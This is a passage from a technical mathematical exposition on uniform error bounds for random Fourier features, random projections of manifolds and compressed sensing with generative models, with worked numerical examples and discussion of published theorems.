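Choosing the radius requires a bound on the slope. The gradient of $\cos(w_i \cdot z)$ with respect to $z$ is $-w_i \sin(w_i \cdot z)$, whose length is at most that of $w_i$. A vector of 150,528 standard normal entries has length close to $\sqrt{D} \approx 388$, give or take 0.7, and the average length over many thousands of vectors varies much less. The kernel has slope at most 0.61, so $\Lambda = 390$ is a safe bound, with a chance of failure too small to affect $\delta$.

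When $x$ and $y$ each move by $r$, their difference moves by up to $2r$, so the gaps contribute at most 0.05 to the error if $2r \times 390 \le 0.05$. This gives $r = 6.4 \times 10^{-5}$. The net has at most $(3/r)^{10} \approx 46{,}800^{10}$ points, about $5 \times 10^{46}$.

The union bound has to cover all pairs of net points, which doubles the logarithm:

$$m \ge 800\left(\log 200 + 2 \times 10 \times \log 46{,}800\right) = 800\,(5.3 + 215.1) \approx 1.8 \times 10^5.$$

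If $M$ had as many dimensions as the image has coordinates, the same calculation would have $D$ in place of $d$.

| Guarantee | Points in the net | Features |
|---|---|---|
| One pair, fixed in advance | none needed | 4,239 |
| Every pair on $M$, $d = 10$ | $5 \times 10^{46}$ | $1.8 \times 10^5$ |
| Every pair, with $d$ replaced by $D$ | about $10^{703{,}000}$ | $2.6 \times 10^9$ |

In single precision the weights for the manifold take up about 106 gigabytes, and those for the last row about 1.6 petabytes.

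The constant 3 in the covering number is a mild assumption. If $M$ is instead the torus traced by ten independent joints, whose volume is $(2\pi)^{10}$, the covering lemma adds about 13 to the metric entropy. This increase doubles for pairs, so the argument requires about 21,000 more features.

Dividing the error equally between the net and the gaps keeps the algebra simple but requires more features than necessary. The number of features $m$ grows with the inverse square of the error allowed at the net's points, while allowing less error in the gaps requires a finer net, which increases $m$ only logarithmically. Giving the gaps 4 per cent of the error and the net 96 per cent reduces $m$ from 176,000 to about 59,000.

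### What remains of the ambient dimension

The number of coordinates $D$ still affects the number of features. The gradients of the features have length about $\sqrt{D}$, which affects $\Lambda$, then the radius and finally the logarithm. Since $\log\sqrt{D} = \tfrac12 \log D$, $D$ contributes $800 \times d \log D$, or about 95,000, of the 176,000 features. This is more than half of the total, but it grows slowly with $D$. Doubling the number of pixels adds about 5,500 features, and multiplying it by 100 adds 37,000.

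Much of this contribution comes from a crude estimate of the slope. The gradient of $\hat{k}$ is an average of the vectors $w_i$, each multiplied by a number between −1 and 1. The bound of 390 would be right if the vectors all pointed the same way, but independent random vectors in a high-dimensional space are nearly perpendicular, so their average is much shorter. A standard bound on the largest singular value of a random matrix limits the slope of $\hat{k}$ to about $1 + \sqrt{D/m}$ everywhere at once, which is about 2.2 for $m$ near 100,000. Replacing 390 with $\Lambda \approx 2.8$, which is about 140 times smaller, reduces the number of features required under the equal division of the error only from 176,000 to 98,000.

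Using both the sharper slope and the better division of the error gives about 38,000. These savings come from carrying out the same five steps more carefully.

### When the slope is random

The original proof handles the slope in another way. Rahimi and Recht cover the differences $x - y$ instead of the pairs, since $\hat k$ depends on nothing else, and they use only the second moment of the slope. The expected value of $\Lambda^2$ is at most the expected value of $\|w\|^2$, which is $D$ for the Gaussian kernel. Markov's inequality then gives

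$$P\left(\Lambda > \frac{\varepsilon}{2r}\right) \le \frac{4r^2 D}{\varepsilon^2}.$$

For inputs that fill a ball in all $D$ coordinates, the total failure probability at radius $r$ is at most $a\,r^{-D} + b\,r^2$. Here $a$ is proportional to $e^{-m\varepsilon^2/8}$, and $b = 4D/\varepsilon^2$. A finer net has more points at which the concentration bound can fail, while a coarser one leaves gaps that only a gentle slope can bridge. The two terms are equal when $r^{D+2} = a/b$, and their sum is then proportional to $a^{2/(D+2)}$. This is why the published bound contains the factor

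$$\exp\left(-\frac{m\varepsilon^2}{4(D+2)}\right).$$

*On the Error of Random Fourier Features* optimises the radius exactly and replaces Hoeffding's inequality with Bernstein's, which also uses the variance. For the Gaussian kernel, the variance of each cosine is at most one half, which nearly halves the number of features needed. For the image example with inputs in a ball of diameter 2, the paper's formula gives about 860 million features, a third of the number in the table. The number is smaller partly because the differences between points of a ball form another ball of the same dimension $D$. On a curved manifold this is not true in general, and the differences can form a set of dimension $2d$.

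Markov's inequality is weak, so using it makes the width depend more strongly on $\delta$. Solving the published bound for $m$ multiplies $\log(1/\delta)$ by $D + 2$, whereas the five-step formula has $\log(1/\delta)$ as a separate term. Using Markov's inequality on a manifold, with a net of pairs, would multiply $\log(1/\delta)$ by $d + 1$. In the example with $d = 10$, lowering $\delta$ from 0.01 to one in a million would then take about 81,000 more features, compared with 7,400 using the concentration of the average weight length.

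The weights do not always have a finite second moment. The Laplacian kernel $e^{-\|x-y\|_1}$, where $\|\cdot\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute coordinates, has a sharp peak at zero, and its weights follow a Cauchy distribution, which has no finite mean. *On the Error of Random Fourier Features* points out that the published bound is vacuous in such a case. The five steps still work, because even a very loose bound on $\Lambda$ is enough. In the image example, all the Cauchy weights are below about $7 \times 10^{13}$ in absolute value with probability 99.9 per cent, so $\Lambda$ is at most about $3 \times 10^{16}$. The calculation gives roughly 690,000 features, four times as many as for the Gaussian kernel.

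Rahimi and Recht's second construction for kernels of this type, random binning, assigns inputs to the cells of randomly shifted grids. Its features are discontinuous at the cell boundaries, so they have no Lipschitz constant. The proof divides the input region into small boxes on which the features are constant, so only the kernel varies within each box.

Many users of random features replace the cosine and sine with a single coordinate $\sqrt{2}\cos(w_i \cdot x + b_i)$, where $b_i$ is a random phase. This adds a noise term that depends on $x + y$ to the inner product, and each summand ranges from −2 to 2 instead of −1 to 1. Hoeffding's inequality therefore requires four times as many weight vectors, or twice as many coordinates. In 2015, *On the Error of Random Fourier Features* reported that all three machine-learning libraries its authors knew to include random features used the random-phase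 version, although the cosine-sine version has lower variance for the Gaussian kernel.

### What an error of 0.1 is worth

A uniform bound on the kernel leads to a bound on predictions. In kernel ridge regression, which fits a function to labelled examples while penalising its complexity, replacing $k$ by $\hat k$ changes the prediction at any input by at most

$$\frac{\lambda_0 + 1}{\lambda_0^2}\,\sigma_y\,\varepsilon,$$

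according to *On the Error of Random Fourier Features*. Here $\sigma_y$ is the typical size of the labels and $\lambda_0$ the strength of the penalty per training example. With $\lambda_0 = 1$, a kernel error of 0.1 changes predictions by at most a fifth of the typical label. With $\lambda_0 = 0.1$ the bound is 11 times the typical label, which is useless, and reducing it to a tenth of a label would take more than 10,000 times as many features.

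In practice, far fewer features are often enough. Rahimi and Recht used between 50 and 5,000. On 32,000 census records with 123 coordinates each, 500 features gave a test error of 14.9 per cent after 9 seconds, compared with 15.1 per cent after 7 minutes for an exact kernel method. But on 522,000 records of forest cover, 5,000 features gave an error of 11.6 per cent, compared with 2.2 per cent for the exact method, which took 44 hours. Neither result tests the uniform bound, because test error is an average over inputs.

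*On the Error of Random Fourier Features* measured the largest error for inputs on an interval, using up to 10,000 coordinates and 1,000 repetitions for each number of coordinates. It stopped at one dimension because finding the largest error reliably in two already takes a great deal of computation. The error fell in proportion to $m^{-1/2}$, with fitted exponents between −0.502 and −0.496, and all the bounds were well above it. The data show no sign of the logarithm of $1/\varepsilon$ in the width formula, and Sriperumbudur and Szabó remove that logarithm by chaining, a method covered in a later section.

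### The set must come before the weights

Step 1 applies a concentration inequality at a fixed input, and step 3 applies it at every point of the net. Both steps require the net, and so the set $M$, to be independent of the weights. This *independence condition* is easy to overlook because it does not appear in the formula for $m$.

Suppose someone chooses $M$ after drawing the 176,000 weight vectors of the example. The weights form a random matrix with 176,000 rows and 150,528 columns. Its smallest singular values are much smaller than a typical one, so there are directions $u$ of length 1 in which the products $w_i \cdot u$ have a root-mean-square size of about 0.08 instead of 1. Let $M$ be the 10-dimensional unit sphere in the space spanned by eleven such directions. It satisfies the same covering bound as before. For two opposite points of this sphere, at distance 2, the products $w_i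 \cdot (x-y)$ are mostly small, so nearly all the cosines are close to 1 and $\hat{k}$ is about 0.99, while the kernel is $e^{-2} \approx 0.14$. The error is 0.85, although the theorem guarantees an error below 0.1 with probability 99 per cent for any sphere chosen before the weights are drawn.

The guarantee thus holds for each $M$ separately, not for all of them at once. The union bound extends it to any finite list of candidates. Covering a million possible manifolds takes $800 \log 10^6$, or about 11,000, more features.

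Random features satisfy the condition by construction if the weights come from a random-number generator and never change. Rahimi and Recht stress that their method approximates the kernel function itself and does not use the data. If a network trains its first layer, the weights depend on the training inputs, and the argument no longer applies as it stands.

Only the set $M$ must be fixed in advance, and individual inputs from it may depend on the weights in any way. *Information-Based Exploration via Random Features for Reinforcement Learning* (Radji and Maillard, 2026) relies on this kind of guarantee. Its software agent receives a bonus, computed from random features, for visiting unfamiliar states. The weights therefore influence which states the agent visits, and only a uniform guarantee over a fixed state space covers them. In the paper's bound, the number of features is proportional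 to the number of state coordinates. If the states lay on a manifold fixed in advance, the argument above would replace the number of coordinates with the manifold's intrinsic dimension.

A related mistake can make the dimension seem to vanish. *The Error Probability of Random Fourier Features is Dimensionality Independent* (Li and Honorio, 2017) claims a bound that does not contain $D$ and holds uniformly over a full ball. For a single difference $z = x - y$, the products $w_i \cdot z$ have the same distribution as $\alpha_i \|z\|$, where the $\alpha_i$ are independent standard normal numbers. The proof makes this replacement inside the supremum over all $z$, using the same $\alpha_i$ for every direction. This leaves a supremum over only the length of $z$, which the five steps can bound with a net on an interval.

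The result is correct for differences along one fixed line but false for the ball. With fewer features than coordinates, some direction is perpendicular to every $w_i$. All the cosines equal 1 along that direction, so the error at distance 2 is $1 - e^{-2} \approx 0.86$. For the image example with 100,000 features, the claimed probability of an error above 0.1 is less than $10^{-36}$, while the true probability is 1.

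The same observation gives a lower bound. A uniform guarantee over the unit ball of image space needs at least 150,528 features, however it is proved. For a 10-dimensional manifold, 38,000 or 59,000 suffice, so low intrinsic dimension reduces the number of features required, not just an upper bound on that number.

### A theorem for manifolds

Dutta and Dutta (2026), in *Low-Dimensional Embeddings for Gaussian Kernels on Manifolds*, prove a uniform bound on Gaussian kernel values for a smooth, compact manifold of reach $\tau$. For any $\varepsilon < \tau/2$, with probability at least $1 - \delta$ the error $|\hat{k}(x,y) - k(x,y)|$ is at most $\varepsilon$ for all $x$ and $y$ in $M$, provided that the number of features is at least a constant times

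$$\frac{d}{\varepsilon^2}\,\log\left(\frac{\mathrm{vol}(M)^2\, D^{2d}}{\omega_d^2\, \tau^{2d}\, \varepsilon^{2d+1}\, \delta}\right).$$

The ambient dimension appears only inside the logarithm. The exponent $2d$ is also inside the logarithm, and taking it out gives a second factor of $d$, so the paper advises reading the bound as $d^2/\varepsilon^2$, up to logarithms.

The extra factor comes from the proof, which places a net of radius $\tau\varepsilon/(12D)$ on $M$ and considers pairs of net points. Near each pair, the differences $x - y$ lie close to a flat space of dimension at most $2d$ spanned by the two tangent planes. Dutta and Dutta bound the error on a ball in this flat space, extend the bound to the nearby curved patch, and take a union bound over all pairs. On a flat space of dimension $2d$, the failure probability has an exponent of about $-m\varepsilon^2/(2d)$, as in Rahimi and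 Recht's result. The logarithm of the number of pairs is proportional to $d$, so the union bound requires a width proportional to $d^2$.

For kernel values, going through flat spaces is unnecessary. The five steps go directly from net points to their neighbours and give a width linear in $d$. In the image example, with the unit sphere as $M$, the expression in the theorem is about 296,000 before its unspecified constant, and the corresponding expression in the direct argument is 22,000 before its constant of 8. The direct argument also holds under a weaker condition on the manifold's reach. At $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the theorem requires a reach above 0.2, while the covering lemma requires only a reach above the net's radius of $6.4 \times 10^{-5}$.

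Dutta and Dutta illustrate the gain over bounds for a ball with a slow helix, the curve

$$x(s) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{D}}\left(\cos\frac{s}{D}, \sin\frac{s}{D}, \cos\frac{2s}{D}, \sin\frac{2s}{D}, \ldots, \cos\frac{s}{2}, \sin\frac{s}{2}\right), \qquad 0 \le s \le 2\pi.$$

The curve spans all $D$ dimensions, since no hyperplane through the origin contains it, and a bound for the smallest ball containing it would grow in proportion to $D$. Yet its length is about 1.3 for every large $D$, and its reach does not shrink as $D$ grows. At $D = 150{,}528$, a net of radius $6.4 \times 10^{-5}$ needs about 10,000 points, and the five steps give 19,000 features for an error of 0.1 at all pairs of points.

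The flat spaces are useful for the same paper's main theorem, which bounds the relative error of distances computed from the kernel. When two inputs are very close, an additive error of 0.1 can be larger than the distance, and a Lipschitz bound on the error is not enough.

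## Preserving the distance between every pair of points: random projections and generative models

The guarantees so far allow a fixed error, such as 0.1, for every input or pair of inputs. A fixed error is of little use for distances between close points. For example, the Gaussian kernel is 1 for identical inputs and 0.9 for inputs 0.46 apart, so random features with a uniform accuracy of 0.1 may be unable to distinguish inputs less than 0.46 apart. Clustering, nearest-neighbour search and signal recovery depend on such short distances, so they need a small *relative* error, which means that every distance is correct to within a given percentage.

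Random linear projections are the simplest case. Let $A$ be a matrix with $m$ rows and $D$ columns whose entries are independent normal variables with mean zero and variance $1/m$. It turns an input $x$ into the $m$ numbers $Ax$. The goal is

$$(1-\varepsilon)\|x-y\| \le \|Ax-Ay\| \le (1+\varepsilon)\|x-y\| \quad \text{for all } x, y \in M.$$

### Finitely many points

For a fixed vector $u$ of length 1, the length of $Au$ is close to 1, and the chance that it differs from 1 by $t$ or more is at most about $2e^{-mt^2/2}$. Because $A$ is linear, the relative error for a pair of points depends only on the direction from one to the other, so the same bound applies to pairs at any distance. A set of $n$ points has fewer than $n^2/2$ pairs, and a union bound over them gives

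$$m \ge \frac{2}{\varepsilon^2}\left(2\log n + \log\frac{1}{\delta}\right).$$

This is a form of the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma of 1984. For a million points, $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0.01$, about 6,450 projections are enough, regardless of how many coordinates the points have.

### Why a net of points is not enough

A *chord* of $M$ is the difference between two of its points. To extend the lemma from a net to all of $M$, the argument of the previous section would move both ends of a chord to their nearest net points. Each end moves by up to $r$, however short the chord is. If the ends are closer together than $r$, both may move to the same net point, and the net then gives no information about the chord.

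In the earlier example of images with $D = 150{,}528$ coordinates, with the 10-dimensional unit sphere as $M$ and $m$ at least 60,000, $A$ stretches no vector by a factor of more than 2.6, except with negligible probability. Suppose the allowed error is 10 per cent and distances between net points are preserved to within 9 per cent. Moving the ends of a chord to their nearest net points changes its projected length by up to $5.2r$ and its true length by up to $2r$. Adding the 9 per cent error on the extra $2r$ gives a total of about $7.4r$, which is within the remaining 1 per cent only if the chord is longer than about $740r$. A finer net lowers this threshold but never brings it to zero.

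### Short chords are nearly tangent

The solution is to treat short chords separately. On a manifold of reach $\tau$, a chord of length $h$ makes an angle with the tangent plane at either end whose sine is at most $h/(2\tau)$. Short chords are therefore nearly tangent to $M$, so for them it is enough to control $A$ on the unit tangent vectors, which form a unit sphere in the $d$-dimensional tangent space at each point.

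Short distances cause no trouble for a net on the tangent directions, because the linear map $A$ stretches a tangent vector by the same factor whatever its length. Suppose $A$ stretches every vector in a net of radius 0.008 on the unit sphere of the tangent space by a factor of at most 1.08, and let $a$ be the largest factor by which it stretches any unit tangent vector. The unit vector that attains $a$ differs from some net vector by a tangent vector of length at most 0.008, which $A$ maps to a vector of length at most $0.008a$. So $a \le 1.08 + 0.008a$, which gives $a \le 1.089$. The lower bound follows in the same way.

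For the sphere, a net of radius $r = 10^{-5}$ completes the proof. The argument over pairs of net points works for chords longer than 0.0074. Shorter chords make an angle of at most 0.0038 with the tangent plane at the nearest net point, which adds less than 1 per cent to the error. The net has at most $(3 \times 10^5)^{10}$ points. The union bound over pairs of these points requires about 64,000 projections, and the union bound over tangent directions requires slightly fewer.

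| Distances correct to within 10 per cent | Projections |
|---|---|
| One pair, fixed in advance | 1,060 |
| Every pair among a million points | 6,450 |
| Every pair on the 10-dimensional sphere | 64,000 |

With an error of 50 per cent instead of 10, the same calculation gives about 2,400 projections for the sphere.

### Random projections of manifolds

Baraniuk and Wakin (2006), in *Random Projections of Smooth Manifolds*, proved the general theorem by this division into long and short chords. In the present notation, a number of projections of order

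$$\frac{d\,\log\!\big(D\,\mathrm{vol}(M)\,\kappa\,/\,(\tau\varepsilon)\big)\,\log(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2}$$

preserves all distances on $M$ to within a factor $1 \pm \varepsilon$, with probability at least $1-\delta$. The constant $\kappa$ comes from the covering number of $M$ and is at most 3 at small radii. The paper adds that more careful counting greatly weakens the dependence on $\delta$.

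The proof chooses anchor points on $M$ and a net of tangent vectors at each anchor, then applies the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma to all of these points and vectors. A bound on how fast tangent planes rotate extends the result from the tangent planes at the anchors to all tangent planes. The proof treats a chord as short if its endpoints are less than ten anchor spacings apart along $M$.

The ambient dimension $D$ enters because $A$ may stretch a direction outside the net much more than a typical one. To allow for this, Baraniuk and Wakin set the anchor spacing to $\varepsilon^2\tau/(3100D)$. For the sphere above, this spacing is about $2 \times 10^{-11}$, compared with $10^{-5}$ in the direct calculation. With their explicit constants, the theorem then requires about 59 million projections, far more than the 150,528 coordinates, so it guarantees nothing in this example.

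The spacing is also proportional to the reach, so a single tight bend forces a fine net on the whole manifold, even where it is nearly flat. *Tighter bounds for random projections of manifolds* (Clarkson, 2008) sharpened the analysis and reduced its dependence on the maximum curvature.

Baraniuk and Wakin left open whether $D$ could disappear from the formula. They conjectured that this would take further assumptions, such as bounds on third derivatives. Iwen and colleagues prove a bound without $D$ that needs no such assumption. For a manifold without boundary and with $d \ge 2$, they set

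$$\alpha = \frac{\mathrm{vol}(M)}{\omega_d}\left(\frac{41}{\tau}\right)^d, \qquad \beta = \alpha^2 + 3^d\alpha,$$

and the number of projections is proportional to $(\sqrt{\log\beta} + \sqrt{\log(2/\delta)})^2/\varepsilon^2$. The two terms of $\beta$ reflect the two kinds of chord. If $\alpha$ is the size of a net whose radius is a small fraction of the reach, then $\alpha^2$ counts pairs of net points and $3^d\alpha$ counts tangent directions at them. For the 10-dimensional sphere $\log\beta$ is about 78, almost all of it from the pairs. The proof uses nets at many radii, which a later section explains.

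The Gaussian matrix for the sphere has 64,000 rows and about 9.6 billion entries, so storing it takes a lot of memory. Faster alternatives flip the signs of the coordinates at random, apply a Fourier-type transform and keep a random sample of the results. Iwen and colleagues prove embedding theorems for these matrices too, but the number of projections again grows with a power of $\log D$.

A projection that preserves the length of every chord, however short, to within a factor $1 \pm \varepsilon$ also preserves the length of every path on $M$ to within that factor, because the length of a curve is the limit of sums of ever shorter chords. An additive guarantee would imply nothing about path lengths, because the errors of many short chords add up. Baraniuk and Wakin contrast their theorem with Whitney's embedding theorem, which suggests that $2d+1$ measurements can be enough to send distinct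 points of certain manifolds to distinct images. But Whitney's theorem allows two distant points to have nearly the same image, and a little noise then makes them indistinguishable.

### Relative error for kernel distances

The same difficulty arises with random Fourier features. The Gaussian kernel distance between $x$ and $y$ is the distance between their representations in the space where the kernel is an inner product. With $z = x-y$, its square is $2(1-e^{-\|z\|^2/2})$, and the squared distance between the random features of $x$ and $y$ is

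$$\frac{2}{m}\sum_{i=1}^m\big(1-\cos(w_i\cdot z)\big).$$

For small $z$, the first expression is close to $\|z\|^2$ and the second is close to the average of $(w_i \cdot z)^2$, the squared length of a Gaussian random projection of $z$. So random features behave like a linear projection at short distances. The ratio of the two expressions is 0/0 at $z = 0$, and its gradient is unbounded nearby, so the Lipschitz step of the basic argument fails.

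The main theorem of Dutta and Dutta bounds this ratio between $1-2\varepsilon$ and $1+2\varepsilon$ for all pairs of points on $M$ at once. It requires the same number of features, up to constants, as their additive theorem for kernel values. They control the change in the ratio relative to the length of $z$, instead of using an ordinary Lipschitz bound. They then extend the bound from flat spaces to the manifold, as in the proof of the additive theorem.

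The number of features therefore again scales as $d^2/\varepsilon^2$, up to logarithms, whereas linear projections need only one factor of $d$. The paper has no matching lower bound. For $n$ separate points, a constant times $\log n/\varepsilon^2$ features is enough, as in the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, so the second factor of $d$ is probably an artifact of the proof.

The gain is still large for low-dimensional data. In 2017, Chen and Phillips proved a relative-error bound for points in a ball, with a number of features proportional to the dimension of the ball. The slow helix of the previous section fits only into a $D$-dimensional ball. For $D = 150{,}528$, $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0.01$, the ball bound gives about 280 million features, while Dutta and Dutta's bound for the helix gives about 2,300. Both figures omit an unspecified constant factor. Dutta and Dutta note that other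 researchers suspect a gap in Chen and Phillips's proof, and they rely on a separate proof of the concentration inequality they need.

The helix experiment measured the smallest number of features that kept the largest relative error at or below 1 per cent in 95 per cent of random draws. This number did not grow in proportion to $D$. The largest error was computed over sampled points, so other pairs on the curve could have had larger errors.

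Relative accuracy matters for clustering because the points in a cluster are close together. The $k$-means method chooses groups that minimise the total squared distance from the points to their group centres. Under Dutta and Dutta's guarantee, using random features multiplies this total by a factor between $1 - 2\varepsilon$ and $1 + 2\varepsilon$ for every possible grouping. At $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the best grouping for the random features therefore has a total at most 1.5 times that of the best grouping for the exact kernel, when both are measured with the exact kernel.

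Relative accuracy also depends on the kernel. The squared kernel distance of the Laplacian kernel shrinks in proportion to $\|z\|$ as two points approach each other, because the kernel has a sharp peak at zero. For any fixed draw of the weights, however, the squared feature distance shrinks in proportion to $\|z\|^2$. The ratio of the squared feature distance to the squared kernel distance therefore tends to zero, and no finite number of features gives a relative-error guarantee on a manifold. An additive guarantee is possible for this kernel, as the previous section showed.

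### Accepting a small slack

Short chords can be ignored if a small additive error is harmless. Bora, Jalal and colleagues (2017), in *Compressed Sensing using Generative Models*, take this approach in compressed sensing, the problem of recovering a signal $x^*$ with $D$ coordinates from $m < D$ linear measurements $y = Ax^*$, possibly with noise. Many signals produce the same measurements, so recovery requires further knowledge about the signal, and the classical assumption is that it is sparse.

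Bora and colleagues instead assume that the signal lies near the range of a *generator*, a neural network $G$ that turns a latent vector $z$, a short list of $k$ numbers, into an image or other signal. They use gradient descent to search for a latent vector whose output $G(z)$ would produce measurements close to $y$. The range of $G$ has at most $k$ dimensions, but it need not be a manifold. It can have creases or cross itself, and then its reach is zero and short chords need not be close to any tangent plane.

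Their condition on the measurement matrix is

$$\|A(x_1-x_2)\| \ge \gamma\|x_1-x_2\| - \eta \quad \text{for all } x_1, x_2 \text{ in the range of } G,$$

where $\eta$ is the *slack*. The condition has no force for points closer together than $\eta/\gamma$. If the signal is in the range, there is no noise and the search finds a latent vector that fits the measurements exactly, then the left side is zero for the true and the recovered signal. Their distance is therefore at most $\eta/\gamma$.

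Recovering even a single signal requires this condition for many points at once, because the search chooses its answer after seeing the measurements.

### Covering the range of a generator

The net comes from the latent space. Suppose $G$ has Lipschitz constant $\Lambda$ and the latent vectors lie in a ball of radius $R$. A net of radius $\eta/\Lambda$ for this ball has at most $(4\Lambda R/\eta)^k$ points. Since $G$ stretches distances by a factor of at most $\Lambda$, the images of these points form a net of radius $\eta$ for the range, and

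$$\log N(\text{range}, \eta) \le k\log\frac{4\Lambda R}{\eta}.$$

For $k = 20$, $\Lambda R = 10^4$ and $\eta = 0.1$, this is $20\log(4 \times 10^5)$, or about 258. The formula does not involve volume, reach or the number of coordinates.

The union bound over pairs of net points doubles the logarithm. With $\gamma = 1/2$, a pair fails only if $A$ shrinks its distance by more than half, which has probability at most about $e^{-m/8}$. With $\delta = 0.01$, about 4,200 measurements are enough for the net's points. In general, the sufficient number is of order $k\log(\Lambda R/\eta)$ for a fixed $\gamma$ below 1.

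For points between those of the net, a crude bound on how much $A$ can stretch a vector would multiply the slack by about 15 when $D = 150{,}528$. Shrinking the net's radius by the same factor would cancel this increase but require about 870 more measurements. Bora and colleagues avoid the extra measurements by connecting each point of the range to the net through a sequence of finer and finer nets. Each step in the sequence is half as long as the one before, so $A$ can stretch later steps by larger factors while the stretched lengths still sum to order $\eta$.

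As in the basic argument, a poor estimate of the Lipschitz constant has little effect on the logarithm of the covering number. If a generator has three ReLU layers of at most 784 nodes and no weight above 1 in absolute value, the paper's general bound gives $\Lambda \le 784^3$, or about 480 million. With $R = 10$, this makes $\Lambda R$ almost half a million times larger than in the example, but the logarithm of the covering number only doubles, from 258 to 520.

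The slack is unnecessary for ReLU generators. A ReLU network with $L$ layers of at most $c$ nodes is linear on each of at most about $c^{kL}$ regions of the latent space, so its range is a union of that many flat pieces. Within a piece, the argument for tangent planes controls chords of every length. A chord between two pieces lies in a flat space of at most $2k+1$ dimensions, and counting pairs of pieces instead of single pieces only doubles the logarithm of the count. The resulting number of measurements is of order $kL\log c$, which does not depend on the size of the weights and is about 400 for the generator above.

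### Signals outside the range

Real images do not lie exactly in the range of a generator. The full theorem bounds the recovery error by six times the distance from the signal to the range, plus three times the size of the noise, plus terms for the slack and for an imperfect search. It assumes, but does not prove, that gradient descent comes close to the best latent vector.

The guarantee is uniform for signals in the range but pointwise for signals outside it. The proof requires that $A$ stretch the difference between the signal and the nearest point of the range by at most a factor of two. This holds with high probability for a signal fixed before $A$ is drawn, but across all signals these differences can point in any direction in $\mathbb{R}^D$, so no low-dimensional net covers them.

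Iwen and Maggioni found the same division for manifolds. Their algorithm finds the nearest of many flat patches that approximate $M$ and then solves a least-squares problem on that patch. For a signal fixed in advance, on the order of $d\log(d/\eta)$ measurements give an error bound proportional to the signal's distance from $M$, plus $\eta$. Covering all signals in a tube around $M$ at once takes on the order of $d\log(D/\eta)$ measurements, and the error bound gains a term involving the $\ell_1$ norm of the deviation from $M$.

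Bora and colleagues trained a generator with $k = 20$ on 784-pixel images of handwritten digits. Using it, they reconstructed images from 25 random measurements as accurately as Lasso, a standard method for sparse signals, did from 400. The generator's error stopped improving after about 100 measurements, and Lasso was more accurate beyond 500. For face images with 12,288 values and $k = 100$, Lasso was more accurate only above 5,000 measurements.

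Most of the remaining error came from the generator. On the digits, the error per pixel was 0.009 with 100 measurements and still 0.005 when the search could use the whole image. These errors are averages over test images, so they do not test the uniform guarantee. But they show recovery with far fewer measurements than the 4,200 the covering argument requires, which is more than the number of pixels.

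### What no method can avoid

Kamath, Karmalkar and Price (2019) proved in *Lower Bounds for Compressed Sensing with Generative Models* that the count of order $k\log(\Lambda R/\eta)$ is unavoidable for Lipschitz generators in general. For any choice of these parameters with $\eta \le \Lambda R/4$, they construct a generator for which every recovery method needs at least on the order of $\min(k\log(\Lambda R/\eta), D)$ measurements, even if it has to succeed only with probability 3/4 for each signal fixed in advance. For this class of generators, a uniform guarantee therefore needs at most a constant factor more measurements than a pointwise one.

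The construction gives the generator a range with many well-separated points. Each latent coordinate moves its own block of output coordinates along a zigzag path between distant points, and an error-correcting code selects combinations of these points that differ in at least half of the blocks. The logarithm of the number of selected combinations is of order $\min(k\log(\Lambda R/\eta), D)$.

To show that the measurements must carry this much information, Kamath and colleagues add about $\log D$ of these points together, each scaled to be a constant factor larger than the one before. A recovery method can identify the largest, subtract its measurements and repeat, so the $m$ measured numbers identify every point in the sum. Each number needs only about $\log D$ bits of precision, so $m$ must be at least on the order of the logarithm of the number of points in the full set.

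The same bound shows that the slack is necessary. A method without slack would satisfy the guarantee for every $\eta > 0$, and the number of measurements this requires rises to order $D$ as $\eta$ shrinks. A general Lipschitz generator can have a range that zigzags at arbitrarily small scales, while smooth manifolds and the ranges of ReLU networks are flat or nearly flat at small enough scales.

Liu and Scarlett (2019), in *Information-Theoretic Lower Bounds for Compressive Sensing with Generative Models*, reached a similar result with a simpler generator. It divides the output into $k$ blocks, and each latent coordinate sets the position and value of the only non-zero entry in its block. With $D = 20{,}000$, $k = 20$ and values between −5 and 5, each block has 1,000 positions and $\Lambda R$ is again $10^4$. The non-zero entries can be arranged in $1000^{20}$ ways, and the logarithm of this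 number is 138. The covering bound is 288, slightly more than for the previous generator, because the latent vectors fill a cube instead of a ball.

Liu and Scarlett also construct ReLU networks that need on the order of $kL\log c/\log D$ measurements, and in some cases $kL\log c$, so the bound for ReLU generators is close to the best possible. All these generators are worst cases, and a trained one may need fewer measurements.

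Generators can also represent sparse signals. Kamath and colleagues build a ReLU network, with two hidden layers and $2k$ inputs, whose range contains every signal with $k$ non-zero coordinates. The theorem of Bora and colleagues, applied to this network, gives recovery of sparse signals from on the order of $k\log D$ measurements, close to the classical result.

### Measurements that lose information

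Many sensors round their readings, and the most extreme keep only the sign of each one. With linear measurements, if $A$ keeps the points of the range apart, recovery works for every signal in the range at once. Preserving distances under $A$ is not enough when the measurements then pass through a discontinuous function such as rounding, and most guarantees for such sensors hold only for a signal fixed in advance.

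Chen, Ng and colleagues (2023), in *A Unified Framework for Uniform Signal Recovery in Nonlinear Generative Compressed Sensing*, prove uniform guarantees for several sensors of this kind. Their recovery method ignores the nonlinearity and fits the readings by least squares over the range of the generator, rescaled if necessary. With a single draw of the measurements, it recovers every signal in the range to within $\varepsilon$ from about $k\log\Lambda/\varepsilon^2$ readings, up to other logarithmic factors, which almost matches the existing pointwise bounds. An earlier framework for sparse signals needed about $k/\varepsilon^4$ readings for a uniform guarantee.

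A signal's size cannot be recovered from signs alone, because doubling the signal leaves them unchanged. Adding a known random offset to each reading before taking its sign removes this ambiguity. The theorem covers readings with and without the offset.

The sign function is not Lipschitz, so the step from net points to their neighbours does not work directly. Chen and colleagues replace each jump with a steep ramp of width $b$, which makes the function Lipschitz. Its Lipschitz constant is large, of order $1/b$, but the number of readings grows only logarithmically with it. The ramp differs from the true function only when a reading falls within $b/2$ of a jump. For a normally distributed reading, the probability of this is proportional to $b$, so a sufficiently small $b$ makes the error negligible.

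## Deep ReLU networks, whose gradients jump between inputs

The sign measurements at the end of the previous section are discontinuous, and replacing each jump with a steep ramp restored the Lipschitz step of the basic argument. ReLU networks have a related problem. The five steps apply to their outputs, which vary continuously with the input, but their gradients with respect to the weights can jump, because a unit contributes nothing to the gradient until it switches on. Analyses of training need to control these gradients at every input, and step 4, which moves from a net point to its neighbours, fails for them.

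### The kernel that governs training

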